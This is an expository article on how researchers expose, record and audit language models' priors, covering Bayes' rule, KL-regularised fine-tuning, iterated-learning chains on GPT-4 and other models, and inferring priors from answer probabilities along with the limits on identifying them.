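# Making a language model's priors explicit, versioned and auditable

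## What a language model's prior is and why it is hidden

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by picking likely continuations. Its answers draw on more than the question contains. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of asking a model how long a particular man will live. The prompt may describe his present state, but the estimate probably also reflects background assumptions about how long men usually live. Statisticians call that background a prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner gives to possibilities before seeing the evidence.

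Human experts can write down their priors for others to dispute, and there are established methods to help them do it. A language model's priors come from its training and are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers have proposed a range of methods for exposing, recording, changing and checking these priors. The methods are easier to judge once it is clear what "prior" means, since people use the word for at least three different things about a model.

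### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a prior and a piece of evidence combine. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(h | d), is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Dividing by P(d) only makes the posteriors sum to one.

Suppose two doctors see the same positive result for the same patient, from a test that is positive for 90% of people who have the infection and 10% of people who do not. Before the test, the first doctor believed there was an outbreak and gave the patient a 50% chance of being infected. Her posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The second doctor thought the infection was rare and started from 1%, so his posterior is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Both reasoned correctly from different prior probabilities,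 so checking their arithmetic would not reveal why they disagree.

The rule is often easier to use with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. The ratio here is 9 for both doctors, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. A third doctor who began at 10% but believed the test to be far more reliable, with a ratio of 81, would also arrive at 90%, so someone who hears only "90%" cannot tell her from the first doctor.

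### Three things that go by the name

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and its weights, the numbers set by training, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an optimisation procedure uses a large body of text to adjust the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets more probability. Fine-tuning then changes the pretrained model's behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and anything the model learns during a conversation comes from the text it is given.

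The sense of "prior" closest to the doctors' is the set of beliefs a model brings to a question, though a model may not have a single such set. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, which is a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights plus a particular context. In tests on two models, beliefs inferred from one line of reasoning predicted behaviour after a different line of reasoning with some success, which suggests that instances of one model tend to believe similar things. But similar beliefs can still be inconsistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, which had to obey elementary rules (for example, the chances of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to one). When they asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rules more than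 half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma-4-31B. So a model may not contain a single table of probabilities, even when it can produce a coherent one on request.

A second sense of "prior" concerns the training procedure. A vast number of functions fit any finite set of data, and training selects one of them. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, describe a learning method's inductive bias as a prior over functions, meaning a tendency to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, define such a prior exactly, as the probability P(f) that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. They estimated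 P(f) for functions that take seven binary inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. They found that simple functions, the ones with short descriptions, were exponentially more probable than complicated ones.

This preference affects how well a network generalises to new cases. Mingard and colleagues compared their networks with a learner that has no preference and picks uniformly among all the functions that fit 64 of the 128 cases. That learner did no better than chance on the other 64. Networks with the usual bias towards simplicity did well when the true function was simple, and networks with a weakened bias did significantly worse. These are toy networks, and nobody has a comparable measurement for a large language model. But Teney and colleagues have indirect evidence about the transformer, the architecture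 behind most language models. They replaced its standard non-linear components with ones tuned to a particular task. The gains were large on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks but small on English text, which suggests that the standard design already favours functions that suit language. Some alignment researchers regard this kind of prior as a safety problem, because it governs how a model extends its training to new cases and nobody chose it for that purpose.

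The third sense takes the pretrained model's whole output distribution as the prior, and later training as the evidence. A common kind of fine-tuning gives each output x a reward r(x), usually a second model's prediction of what people prefer, and pushes the model towards high rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone would ruin the model: the way to get the highest average reward is to put all the probability on the single best-scoring text, and this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the pretrained model. The training maximises

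average reward − β · KL(new, old)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new(x)/old(x)) over the new model's outputs, and β sets how much departure costs. The distribution that does best on this objective is

new(x) ∝ old(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

with the sign ∝ meaning "proportional to": one divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. The reason is short. With a little rearranging the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and this very distribution, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best a model can do is match it.

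Suppose the pretrained model gives two possible answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, B's weight becomes 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 while A's stays at 0.8, so the new model gives B a probability of about 65%. With β = 0.1, it gives B more than 99.9%, which is close to the collapse the penalty is meant to prevent. If the pretrained model had given B only 1%, the same reward at β = 0.5 would have raised it to only about 7%. The pretrained model's probabilities play the same role as the doctors' priors, and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood.

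There are two reasons to be careful with this picture. First, the formula describes where training would end if it fully succeeded, and real training stops short. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Korbak and colleagues also list a regularity in how reward grows during training that their account does not yet explain. Second, the "evidence" in the formula is a score for how much people like an answer, so it can raise the probability that a model gives answer B without anyone having learned anything about whether B is true.

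The three senses describe successive stages. Pretraining combines the architecture's preference among functions with the training text to produce the pretrained distribution. Reward training then reweights that distribution, and the resulting weights determine what the finished model brings to a user's question. The posterior at one stage is the prior at the next, so "the model's prior" is ambiguous unless the writer names the stage. Below, "prior" on its own means the beliefs that a finished model brings to a question.

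### Learning from examples as inference

If models combined those beliefs with evidence as Bayes' rule requires, it would be much easier to work back from answers to priors. The best-known argument that they do something of the kind concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Give GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and it puts the highest probability on "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually hangs together: a biography keeps on being a biography. To predict such text well, a model has to work out which hidden "concept" produced it. On their account a prompt full of examples sets off the same inference:

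p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts (an integral, if they vary continuously). The last factor is a posterior. Its prior is how common each concept was in the pretraining text.

Suppose the odds of "state the nationality" against "state the occupation" start at 1 to 9, and each example is ten times more probable under the first. After one example the odds are 10 to 9, and after two they are 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. The starting odds determine the answer when there are no examples but hardly matter when there are many.

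Xie and colleagues proved that, under fairly strong assumptions, the examples in a prompt outweigh the model's prior as their number grows. The pretraining text has to come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each. The model has to have learned that distribution exactly, and the right concept has to be distinct enough from the others to be identified even though prompts join sentences that no ordinary document would. They also trained small networks on such synthetic text and saw in-context learning emerge. These results show how pretraining could produce implicit Bayesian inference, but they don't establish whether it did so in GPT-3, which learned from much messier text.

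Later theory extends the idea. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and a remainder that shrinks as the context grows. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds a Bayesian account for large models in practical use.

Tests show that language models are not literally Bayesian reasoners. An exact Bayesian ignores the order of a set of examples if that order carries no information, but *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that shuffling such a set can change a model's predictions. A Bayesian's forecasts should also show no predictable drift as it conditions on its own sampled answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question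 many times in a row, and its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before stabilizing. The later stability gives the Bayesian view some support, although Kim and colleagues note that it is necessary for coherence but does not establish it.

The most useful measurement for present purposes is in Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They recorded how probable each answer was to a model before any outside suggestion arrived, then supplied a suggestion and looked at how much the original preferences still counted. In terms of odds, they fitted

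final odds = (prior odds)^w × (effect of the suggestion)

A Bayesian gives the prior a weight of w = 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them underused their priors.

That matters to anyone trying to infer a prior from answers. If the second doctor, who started at 1%, has a weight of 0.4, the same test result now takes him to about 59%. An observer who assumes that he follows Bayes' rule would infer from the 59% that he started at about 14%. That estimate is fourteen times too high, even though the observer knows the doctor's answer and the strength of the evidence exactly.

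### Stated and implicit priors

For this reason, it is safest to define the implicit prior as the prior that best accounts for a model's actual answers, whether or not the model can state it. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) treat the prior they infer as a surrogate that summarises behaviour, and do not assume that the model stores a prior or reasons by Bayes' rule. Zhu and Griffiths study the same kind of prior with iterated learning, which feeds a model's guesses back to it as new evidence.

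A model's stated prior is the one it gives when asked, and there is no general reason for it to match the prior implied by the model's other answers. A model can write "1%" because a sensible text would contain that figure at that point, while its other answers fit a prior of 20%. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

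### Why nobody can simply look

It is hard to read the prior directly from the training text instead of inferring it, because the text runs to trillions of tokens for a large model and developers often keep it secret. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an exception, OLMo, an open model whose developers document what went into the training text and how they filtered it. Even with a complete copy, a reader would have to work out what the training procedure produced from it, which depends on the preference among functions. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random networks to estimate that preference for functions of seven bits, but a similar estimate isn't feasible for functions of whole documents.

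The weights hold the result of all this, but not in a form people can read, and they have no separate entry for a quantity such as male lifespan. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and patterns of language as spread together across billions of opaque parameters, which makes a particular fact hard to inspect or change on its own.

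The remaining option is to infer the prior from the model's outputs. The pretrained distribution is hard to interpret, even though it seems the most accessible of the three priors because anyone with the pretrained weights can compute the probability of any text. It is a distribution over strings, so the probability of a sentence depends on how common its wording is as well as on how likely its content is to be true. Every prompt also supplies some evidence, if only through its phrasing, so an answer always mixes the prior with that evidence, as with the first and third doctors.

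### Explicit, versioned, auditable

People who want models to have "transparent" assumptions may want any of several things, and a method can deliver one without the others.

A prior is explicit if a person or a program can read and test it without running the model. It is versioned if someone has saved a fixed copy under an identifier, so that anyone with access can retrieve it later and compare it with the next version. It is auditable if someone other than its maker can check it against evidence that could show it is wrong.

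A file of weights with a date and a checksum is versioned but not explicit. A table of probabilities that a company pastes into its model's instructions and overwrites every week is explicit but not versioned. If the company numbered and kept its tables but let no outsider see them or query the model, they would be explicit and versioned but not auditable.

A model can also be checked without recording its version, but then it is hard to tell which model was checked. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports an audit in which models served by outside providers decided how much to invest in a business, given a pitch and a profile of the founder, across 248,400 calls. In the first round, the auditors' software did not store the name of the model the provider had served. From the next round on, it logged both the requested and the served name, and the two always matched. The first-round answers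 are still evidence about some model, but the auditors cannot confirm from their records which one.

A written prior could pass all three tests and still have no effect on the model's answers, because the model might be using a different one. Kawada and Kellis found that, on problems with logical constraints, models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it, but adopted the same answer 93 to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. They studied models' judgments of answers, not their priors, but a model could fail to follow a written prior in the same way.

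The natural test is to change the written prior, hold the evidence fixed, and see whether the answers move as far as Bayes' rule requires. If a prompt replaces the first doctor's 50% with 1%, a model that uses the number should drop from 90% to about 8%. Filbry and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave models an explicit prior over eight invented classes of protein, along with the exact rules linking each class to measurements, and compared the models' conclusions with the correct posterior. The conclusions were far from it when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but with reasoning, recent models came very close in the version of the task that has an exact solution. Because the proteins were invented, the models had no beliefs of their own about them that could conflict with the written prior. On a question about real diseases or real people, a model has a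 prior from training as well as the one in the prompt, and the prompt alone does not determine which it will use.

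## Recovering a prior by feeding the model its own guesses

Any single answer from a model mixes its prior with the evidence in the prompt. Iterated learning tries to separate the two by repeatedly replacing the evidence with new evidence generated from the model's last guess, until the original data no longer affect its guesses. Researchers first used the procedure to model how languages change as each generation learns from the one before, and psychologists later used it to measure people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths applied it to GPT-4.

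One of their chains concerns how long men live. The prompt asks what age a random 20-year-old man might reach, and the model answers 65. A computer then picks an age at random between 1 and 65, because someone who happens to meet a man who will die at 65 could meet him at any age up to then. It picks 51, so the next prompt asks about a 51-year-old. The model answers 78, the computer picks 32 from the range 1 to 78, the model answers 89, and so on. Each round has two steps:

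guess: draw h from P(h | d)

new data: draw d from P(d | h)

Here h is the man's lifespan and d is his age when someone meets him. The model guesses h, and the experimenter's program supplies d.

### Why the chain should settle on the prior

Statisticians call this alternation Gibbs sampling. It is a way to draw from the joint distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. Suppose that, across a large number of chains, the current guesses happen to be distributed exactly as the prior P(h). Drawing data from each guess produces pairs that follow the joint distribution P(d | h) · P(h). Redrawing each guess from P(h | d) leaves that distribution unchanged, since

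Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. So once the guesses follow the prior, they go on following it. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the prior is the only distribution with this property, and chains approach it from any starting point.

The medical test from the earlier example, positive for 90% of infected people and 10% of others, illustrates this. Before seeing a test result, a doctor gives each patient a 10% chance of infection. A positive result raises her estimate to 50%, and a negative one lowers it to about 1.2%. She then diagnoses "infected" with that probability. A computer generates a test result for a patient who fits her diagnosis, and she diagnoses again. If her first diagnosis is "infected", the chance that her next one is too is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.012, or 45%. Over the following rounds, the chance of an "infected" diagnosis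 falls to 24%, 15%, 12%, 11% and 10%. If she starts with "not infected", it rises from zero to 6%, 8% and 9%, and also settles at 10%.

This method only works if the reasoner samples each guess from the posterior. The doctor who started with a 1% prior for infection reaches only 8% after a positive test, so if he always named the likelier diagnosis, he would never say "infected", and his chain would indicate a prior of zero. The computer's rule for generating data must also match the reasoner's beliefs about how the data arise.

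Kawada and Kellis measured underuse of the prior, which does less damage. If the doctor with the 10% prior gives her prior odds a weight of 0.4, she answers exactly as a Bayesian who started from about 29% would, so her chain settles there. That is her implicit prior in the sense used here, even though she began with 10%.

### Chains on BERT

An earlier paper, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), used a chain to sample sentences from BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides rather than writing from left to right, so there is no direct way to sample a whole sentence from it. The method instead blanked out one word at a time and sampled a replacement from BERT. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out".

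BERT learned to fill each blank separately, so its answers may not all follow from one distribution over sentences. An earlier sampler visited the positions in a fixed order. Such a chain converges, but different orders can lead to different results. Yamakoshi and colleagues instead chose the position at random each time, relying on a theorem that this procedure converges to a unique distribution. They also gave the chain a small chance of restarting, because it could get stuck on phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", where no single word is likely to change while the others stay.

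Across 5,000 sentences sampled from BERT, the ranking of words by frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text, against 0.48 for a rival sampler. The samples had somewhat too many nouns and too few verbs, and some made little sense ("She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters"). This prior over strings of words is easier to check than a prior over lifespans, but it is less informative about what a model treats as true.

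### The GPT-4 experiments

Zhu and Griffiths had no training text to compare with GPT-4, so they chose questions that psychologists had already put to people in the same kind of chain. They used one snapshot, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, and ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 1 so that the model sampled tokens according to its own probabilities. The prompts asked for only a single number.

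The most elaborate task concerned causes. The prompt described 16 DNA fragments that researchers had exposed to a protein and 16 that they had not, and reported how many in each group had an active gene. GPT-4 then estimated two strengths: w₀, the chance that background factors alone activate the gene, and w₁, the strength of the protein's own effect. For a protein that activates the gene, the program generated the next round of data with the probability

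1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

for exposed fragments, which is the chance that at least one of the two causes succeeds. For a protein that blocks the gene, the probability was w₀(1 − w₁). The chains started from four combinations of strengths and settled after seven or eight steps. The resulting distributions looked much like those of human participants, who tend to assume that the cause under study is strong and to have no firm view about the background. "Looked like" is the right phrase, because the human data were available only as published figures and Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye.

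GPT-4 predicted the number of heads in 100 coin flips from the results of 10 earlier flips. Its guesses drifted towards the extremes, forming one peak near 0% heads and another near 100%. Chains of human guesses show a similar pattern.

The everyday quantities were lifespans, film grosses, film running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and baking times for cakes. In each case, the most common value in GPT-4's prior matched the most common value in people's. The overall shapes of the priors sometimes differed, most clearly for pharaohs. People overestimate pharaohs' reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's predictions were more appropriate. GPT-4's priors were also often narrower than people's. The chains for film grosses needed 11 of their 12 steps to converge and those for poems needed 10, so both had few steps left.

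Zhu and Griffiths tested whether GPT-4 uses the recovered prior in the causal task, since a resemblance to human priors doesn't show that it does. They collected new judgments on groups of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, then used Bayes' rule to predict those judgments from each of three priors. The first was uniform. The second, the "sparse and strong" prior from earlier work on human reasoning, favours a few powerful causes. The third was the prior recovered from the chains. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between prediction and judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

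| Type of cause | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the gene | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Activates the gene | Error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Blocks the gene | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Blocks the gene | Error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The prior from the chains had the highest correlation in both cases, but for blocking causes the uniform prior had a slightly lower error. Most of the margins over the uniform prior are small, partly because with up to 32 fragments in each group, the data largely determine the answer and any reasonable prior predicts it fairly well. There was no such test for coins or everyday quantities.

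Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to future events. When they asked GPT-4 directly when superhuman AI would arrive, it mostly apologised or gave a wide range of dates. In the chains, they asked it to suppose that AI would reach human-level intelligence by a given year and to say when AI might surpass people in all areas. The program then drew the year for the next prompt at random between 2024 and the model's answer. The median answer was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates come from one snapshot from April 2024. They are not forecasts to rely on now, and they may not describe any other model.

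### A prior that nobody holds

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model could produce the coin result without having the prior that the result seems to reveal. Taken at face value, the result means that GPT-4 has an odd prior, in which most coins land on the same side nearly every time.

Suppose a model repeats the frequency it sees. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100, the maximum-likelihood estimate. The program then flips a coin with a 30% chance of heads 10 times. It might get 2 heads, or 5, and the model repeats that new frequency. Every chain eventually reaches 0 or 10 heads and stays there, because at 0 the model predicts no heads and the program produces none, and at 10 the same happens with tails.

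The starting point determines how many chains end at each. From 3 heads, the expected count on the next round is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the same holds at every later step, so the average over many chains remains 3. Once all of them have stopped,

10 × P(all heads) + 0 × P(all tails) = 3

and so 30% of the chains must have ended at all heads. From 7 heads the figure is 70%. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In equal numbers, these average 0.5, so a model that only repeated frequencies would have sent half of the chains to each end. The result would be a symmetrical distribution with two peaks, produced entirely by the procedure.

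Most of this happens within 12 steps. If x is the current share of heads, x(1 − x) is zero only at the extremes. Its average falls by a tenth with each step, to 28% of its initial value after 12. The reported convergence of the coin chains is not reassuring either. Zhu and Griffiths list them as settled after one step but also describe the distribution as shifting gradually towards the extremes. For the causal chains, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects a shift towards higher or lower values. If they also used it for the coins, it could easily have missed a distribution that was spreading evenly in both directions.

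Cui and Yu proposed starting the chains from different places and checking whether they end up with the same distribution. They should if the reasoner samples from a posterior, but not if it repeats frequencies. Cui and Yu ran this check on six models, with starting counts from 0 to 10 heads.

- GPT-4o-mini failed. The share of its chains that ended at all heads rose with the starting count, as the formula predicts.
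- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B passed, but none of them produced two peaks. The Claude models' guesses clustered around 50% heads, while Llama's were mostly towards the low end.
- GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting point, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other extreme. The small model Gemma-2-2B showed the reverse pattern.

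GPT-4o's result is the most awkward for the method. The final distribution is the same whatever the starting point, but Cui and Yu do not interpret it as a belief that coins always land heads. A slight bias against one particular answer grew over many rounds into near certainty.

All six models passed on lifespans. A model that simply repeated the evidence would predict that a man of 51 will die at 51, because a shorter life makes it more probable that one would meet him at that exact age. None of the models did that, so they must have used some information about lifespans beyond the age they were given.

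So the coin distribution should not count as GPT-4's prior unless someone shows that chains started at 0.3 and at 0.7 converge on the same distribution. Cui and Yu did not test the snapshot that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so we don't know whether that snapshot repeated frequencies as GPT-4o-mini did. They also did not test the causal task, where predicting new judgments provides modest support that does not depend on this argument. The lifespan result has stronger support.

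### What the check misses

Passing the check is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cui and Yu treat agreement between starting points as a sign that a model samples. They acknowledge that a deterministic rule could also lead to the same distribution from every start, but argue that in practice such agreement usually signals a prior. The chains about superhuman AI show why that argument may not be enough.

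Suppose a model always replies "ten years after the year you mention". If its current answer is x years after 2024, the program picks a year between 2024 and that answer, which is x/2 years after 2024 on average, and the model adds 10. The average answer settles where x = x/2 + 10, which is 20 years, or 2044. The median settles at about 2043, whatever the starting point. The model's rule specifies the gap between human-level and superhuman AI, but not when either will arrive. The date comes from combining that gap with the program's choice to draw years evenly from 2024 onwards. There is no evidence that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but a gap of nine or ten years would produce a median of 2042.

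Researchers can test separately whether models sample at all, and the evidence is mixed. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with biased expectations about coins but then broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. But a model can update correctly on average and still give nearly the same answer every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this kind of failure. When the model has to produce one draw per call, the draws do not follow the target distribution, even when the request is simply for a random number. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, one at a time, and got a badly skewed distribution. The instruction-tuned version had further biases of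 its own.

The chain is still somewhat useful if the model reports its average expectation instead of sampling, but it makes the prior look narrower than it is. Suppose the model's prior for some proportion has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.11, and each round brings 75 yes-or-no observations. If the prior is a beta distribution, the usual bell-like form for proportions, the chain will correctly centre on 0.37, but its standard deviation will be only about 0.08. This could be one reason why GPT-4's priors came out narrower than people's, though nobody has established that.

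Choi and colleagues ran chains over several variables, redrawing one at a time given the rest. Even if the model's answers fit no single set of beliefs, such a chain has a unique end distribution as long as every value always has some chance of appearing. They describe this distribution as a compromise among the answers. The compromise can be more accurate than the model's first attempt. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether 64 claims about maths problems were true, it was right 89% of the time after repeated redrawing, compared with 79% after a single pass in random order. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) treats the end of a chain as the fixed point of a repeated process and doesn't call it a prior. "Fixed point" is the safer description for a model that fails to sample.

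### Newer models

The closest replication is Yan, Zhu and Zhu's *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026). They ran chains on 20 models, including several from the GPT-5 family, Grok-4.1-Fast and Llama-4-Maverick. The task was a trust game, in which player A sends part of $10 to player B, the amount sent triples, and B decides how much to return. In each prompt, the model saw five past exchanges and predicted what fraction B would return next. The program used this prediction to generate five new exchanges.

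Their design deals with much of Cui and Yu's objection. They ran 30 chains of 30 steps from each of nine starting fractions between 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 8,100 rounds per model. They then compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, and all the models met the usual standard for convergence, typically within 20 steps. A model that repeated the observed fraction should have failed this test, because its chains would still have averaged their starting fractions at the end. However, they prompted the models for a best prediction, while the theory requires a random draw, so the spread of these priors is less trustworthy than their centres.

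GPT-4.1's prior came closest to the human distribution, in which B returns 37% on average. The priors of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast had lower averages, and those of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks. Yan and colleagues also tested whether the prior predicted new choices by GPT-4.1, this time after a single past exchange, so that the prior had more influence. The error was 0.119 with the model's own recovered prior, 0.127 with the human prior and 0.161 with a uniform prior. This is better evidence than the causal task provided that the model uses something like the recovered prior, although the human prior predicted its choices almost as well.

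GPT-4.1's prior also changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt gave player A an occupation or a famous name, the average expected return ranged from 30% to 45%. A versioned record of such a prior therefore has to include the exact prompt as well as the model snapshot.

In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) adapted the method to images and tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A model saw two generated pictures that differed in one of ten adjustable features and, instead of giving a number, chose the one that better fitted a word such as "trustworthy". The chosen picture went into the next comparison, forming a chain. If the model picks each picture with a probability proportional to how well it fits, the pictures in the chain follow the model's prior for that word.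 They ran 10 chains of 2,000 comparisons for each combination of word and model.

On average across the four models, the feature most strongly associated with "intelligent" was glasses, and for "trustworthy" it was smiling. When choosing who looked attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking, all four models favoured faces further from the "East Asian" end of one feature. When Cherep and colleagues had the models rate pictures on a scale, varying one feature at a time, the distributions were flatter, so an auditor who used only ratings could have missed some of these associations. But the chains can reveal only what the image generator can draw, and they leave open whether the preferences affect decisions about real people. The model's choices also have to vary in the right proportions. If it always picked the better picture, the chain would move towards the face it ranked highest,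 and the prior would look more extreme than it is.

All of these chains depend on how a model's answers vary from one call to the next. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by working backwards to a prior from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

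## Inferring a prior from answer probabilities

If a question has a short list of possible answers, anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the probability of each answer without sampling. Cheng and colleagues collect these probabilities over many prompts with the same list of answers, then look for the one prior that best accounts for all of them.

### The estimate

Taking logarithms turns the odds form of Bayes' rule from a product into a sum, which is easier to take apart. For a question with K possible answers, the method picks one answer as a reference and describes each of the others by its log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability divided by the reference answer's probability. For each prompt i,

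yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

- yᵢ is the list of K − 1 log-ratios from the model's answer probabilities on prompt i.
- u is the same kind of list for the prior. It has no i because all the prompts share it.
- δᵢ is the evidence, meaning how strongly the content of prompt i favours each answer over the reference.
- The noise is whatever remains. Cheng and colleagues assume that it follows a bell curve around zero with variance σ².

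The analyst also needs a starting assumption about u, which is in effect a prior about the prior. Cheng and colleagues use another bell curve around zero, with variance 1/τ. Since u = 0 means that all answers are equally likely, this assumption pulls the estimate towards an even spread, and a larger τ pulls harder. With m prompts, the best estimate of u minimises

Σ‖yᵢ − u − δᵢ‖² / (2σ²) + τ‖u‖² / 2

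where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of a list's entries. The first part grows as u fits the answers less well, and the second grows as u moves away from zero. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ − u) / σ² = τu

and collecting the terms in u gives

u = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

The formula for u subtracts the evidence from each prompt's log-ratios, adds up the results, and divides the sum by slightly more than the number of prompts. One of the experiments used 200 prompts and τ = 1. If σ² were also 1, the divisor would be 201, so the pull towards an even spread would hardly matter. Exponentiating each entry of u, counting the reference answer as 1, and dividing by the total turns u back into probabilities.

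The equation assumes that the model gives its prior full weight. If the model underuses its prior, as Kawada and Kellis found on arithmetic problems, the estimated prior will be closer to uniform than the actual one.

### One set of answers, two priors

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the average log-ratios of the first two, relative to the third, are 1.0 and 0.2. An analyst who thinks the prompts carry no evidence sets δ to zero. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.22 and 1, so the prior is about 55%, 25% and 20%.

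Now suppose a colleague notices that every prompt contains a phrase that favours the first answer, and estimates the evidence as (0.5, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, 0.2), and the prior becomes about 43%, 32% and 26%. Both priors fit the answers equally well. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which prior is correct, since adding any amount to u and subtracting it from every δᵢ leaves the predictions unchanged. Any prior fits these answers if the analyst assumes the right evidence.

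Statisticians say that such data do not identify the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the statistician Dawid's formal definition, which here means that once the analyst knows the sum of prior and evidence, she learns nothing more from the answers about how to divide it. She may still learn something about the prior from the sum. If she expects both parts to be around zero, give or take 1, and finds that they sum to 1.0, her best estimate of the prior is 0.5, give or take 0.7. Adding more prompts will not shrink that 0.7.

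The calculation of the error bars treats δ as known, so the variance of each entry of u, which is σ²/(m + τσ²) in the formula above, shrinks as prompts accumulate. With 200 prompts and σ² = 1, the 95% interval for the first answer in the example would run from about 51% to 59%, which excludes the colleague's 43%. Tight intervals show only that the estimate is precise if the assumption about the evidence is right, so they don't establish that the data identify the priors well, as Cheng and colleagues conclude from their results.

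Researchers who infer people's priors from their behaviour face the same problem. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports that a person's prior uncertainty and sensory noise are hard to estimate together, because behaviour depends mainly on the balance between them. Fixing one at its true value improved the estimates considerably, and a real study could measure that value in a separate experiment. The equivalent for a language model would be to measure how far a given piece of evidence moves it, and use that as δ. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly uses a calibration sample with known reference probabilities to learn how a model's answer probabilities relate to them.

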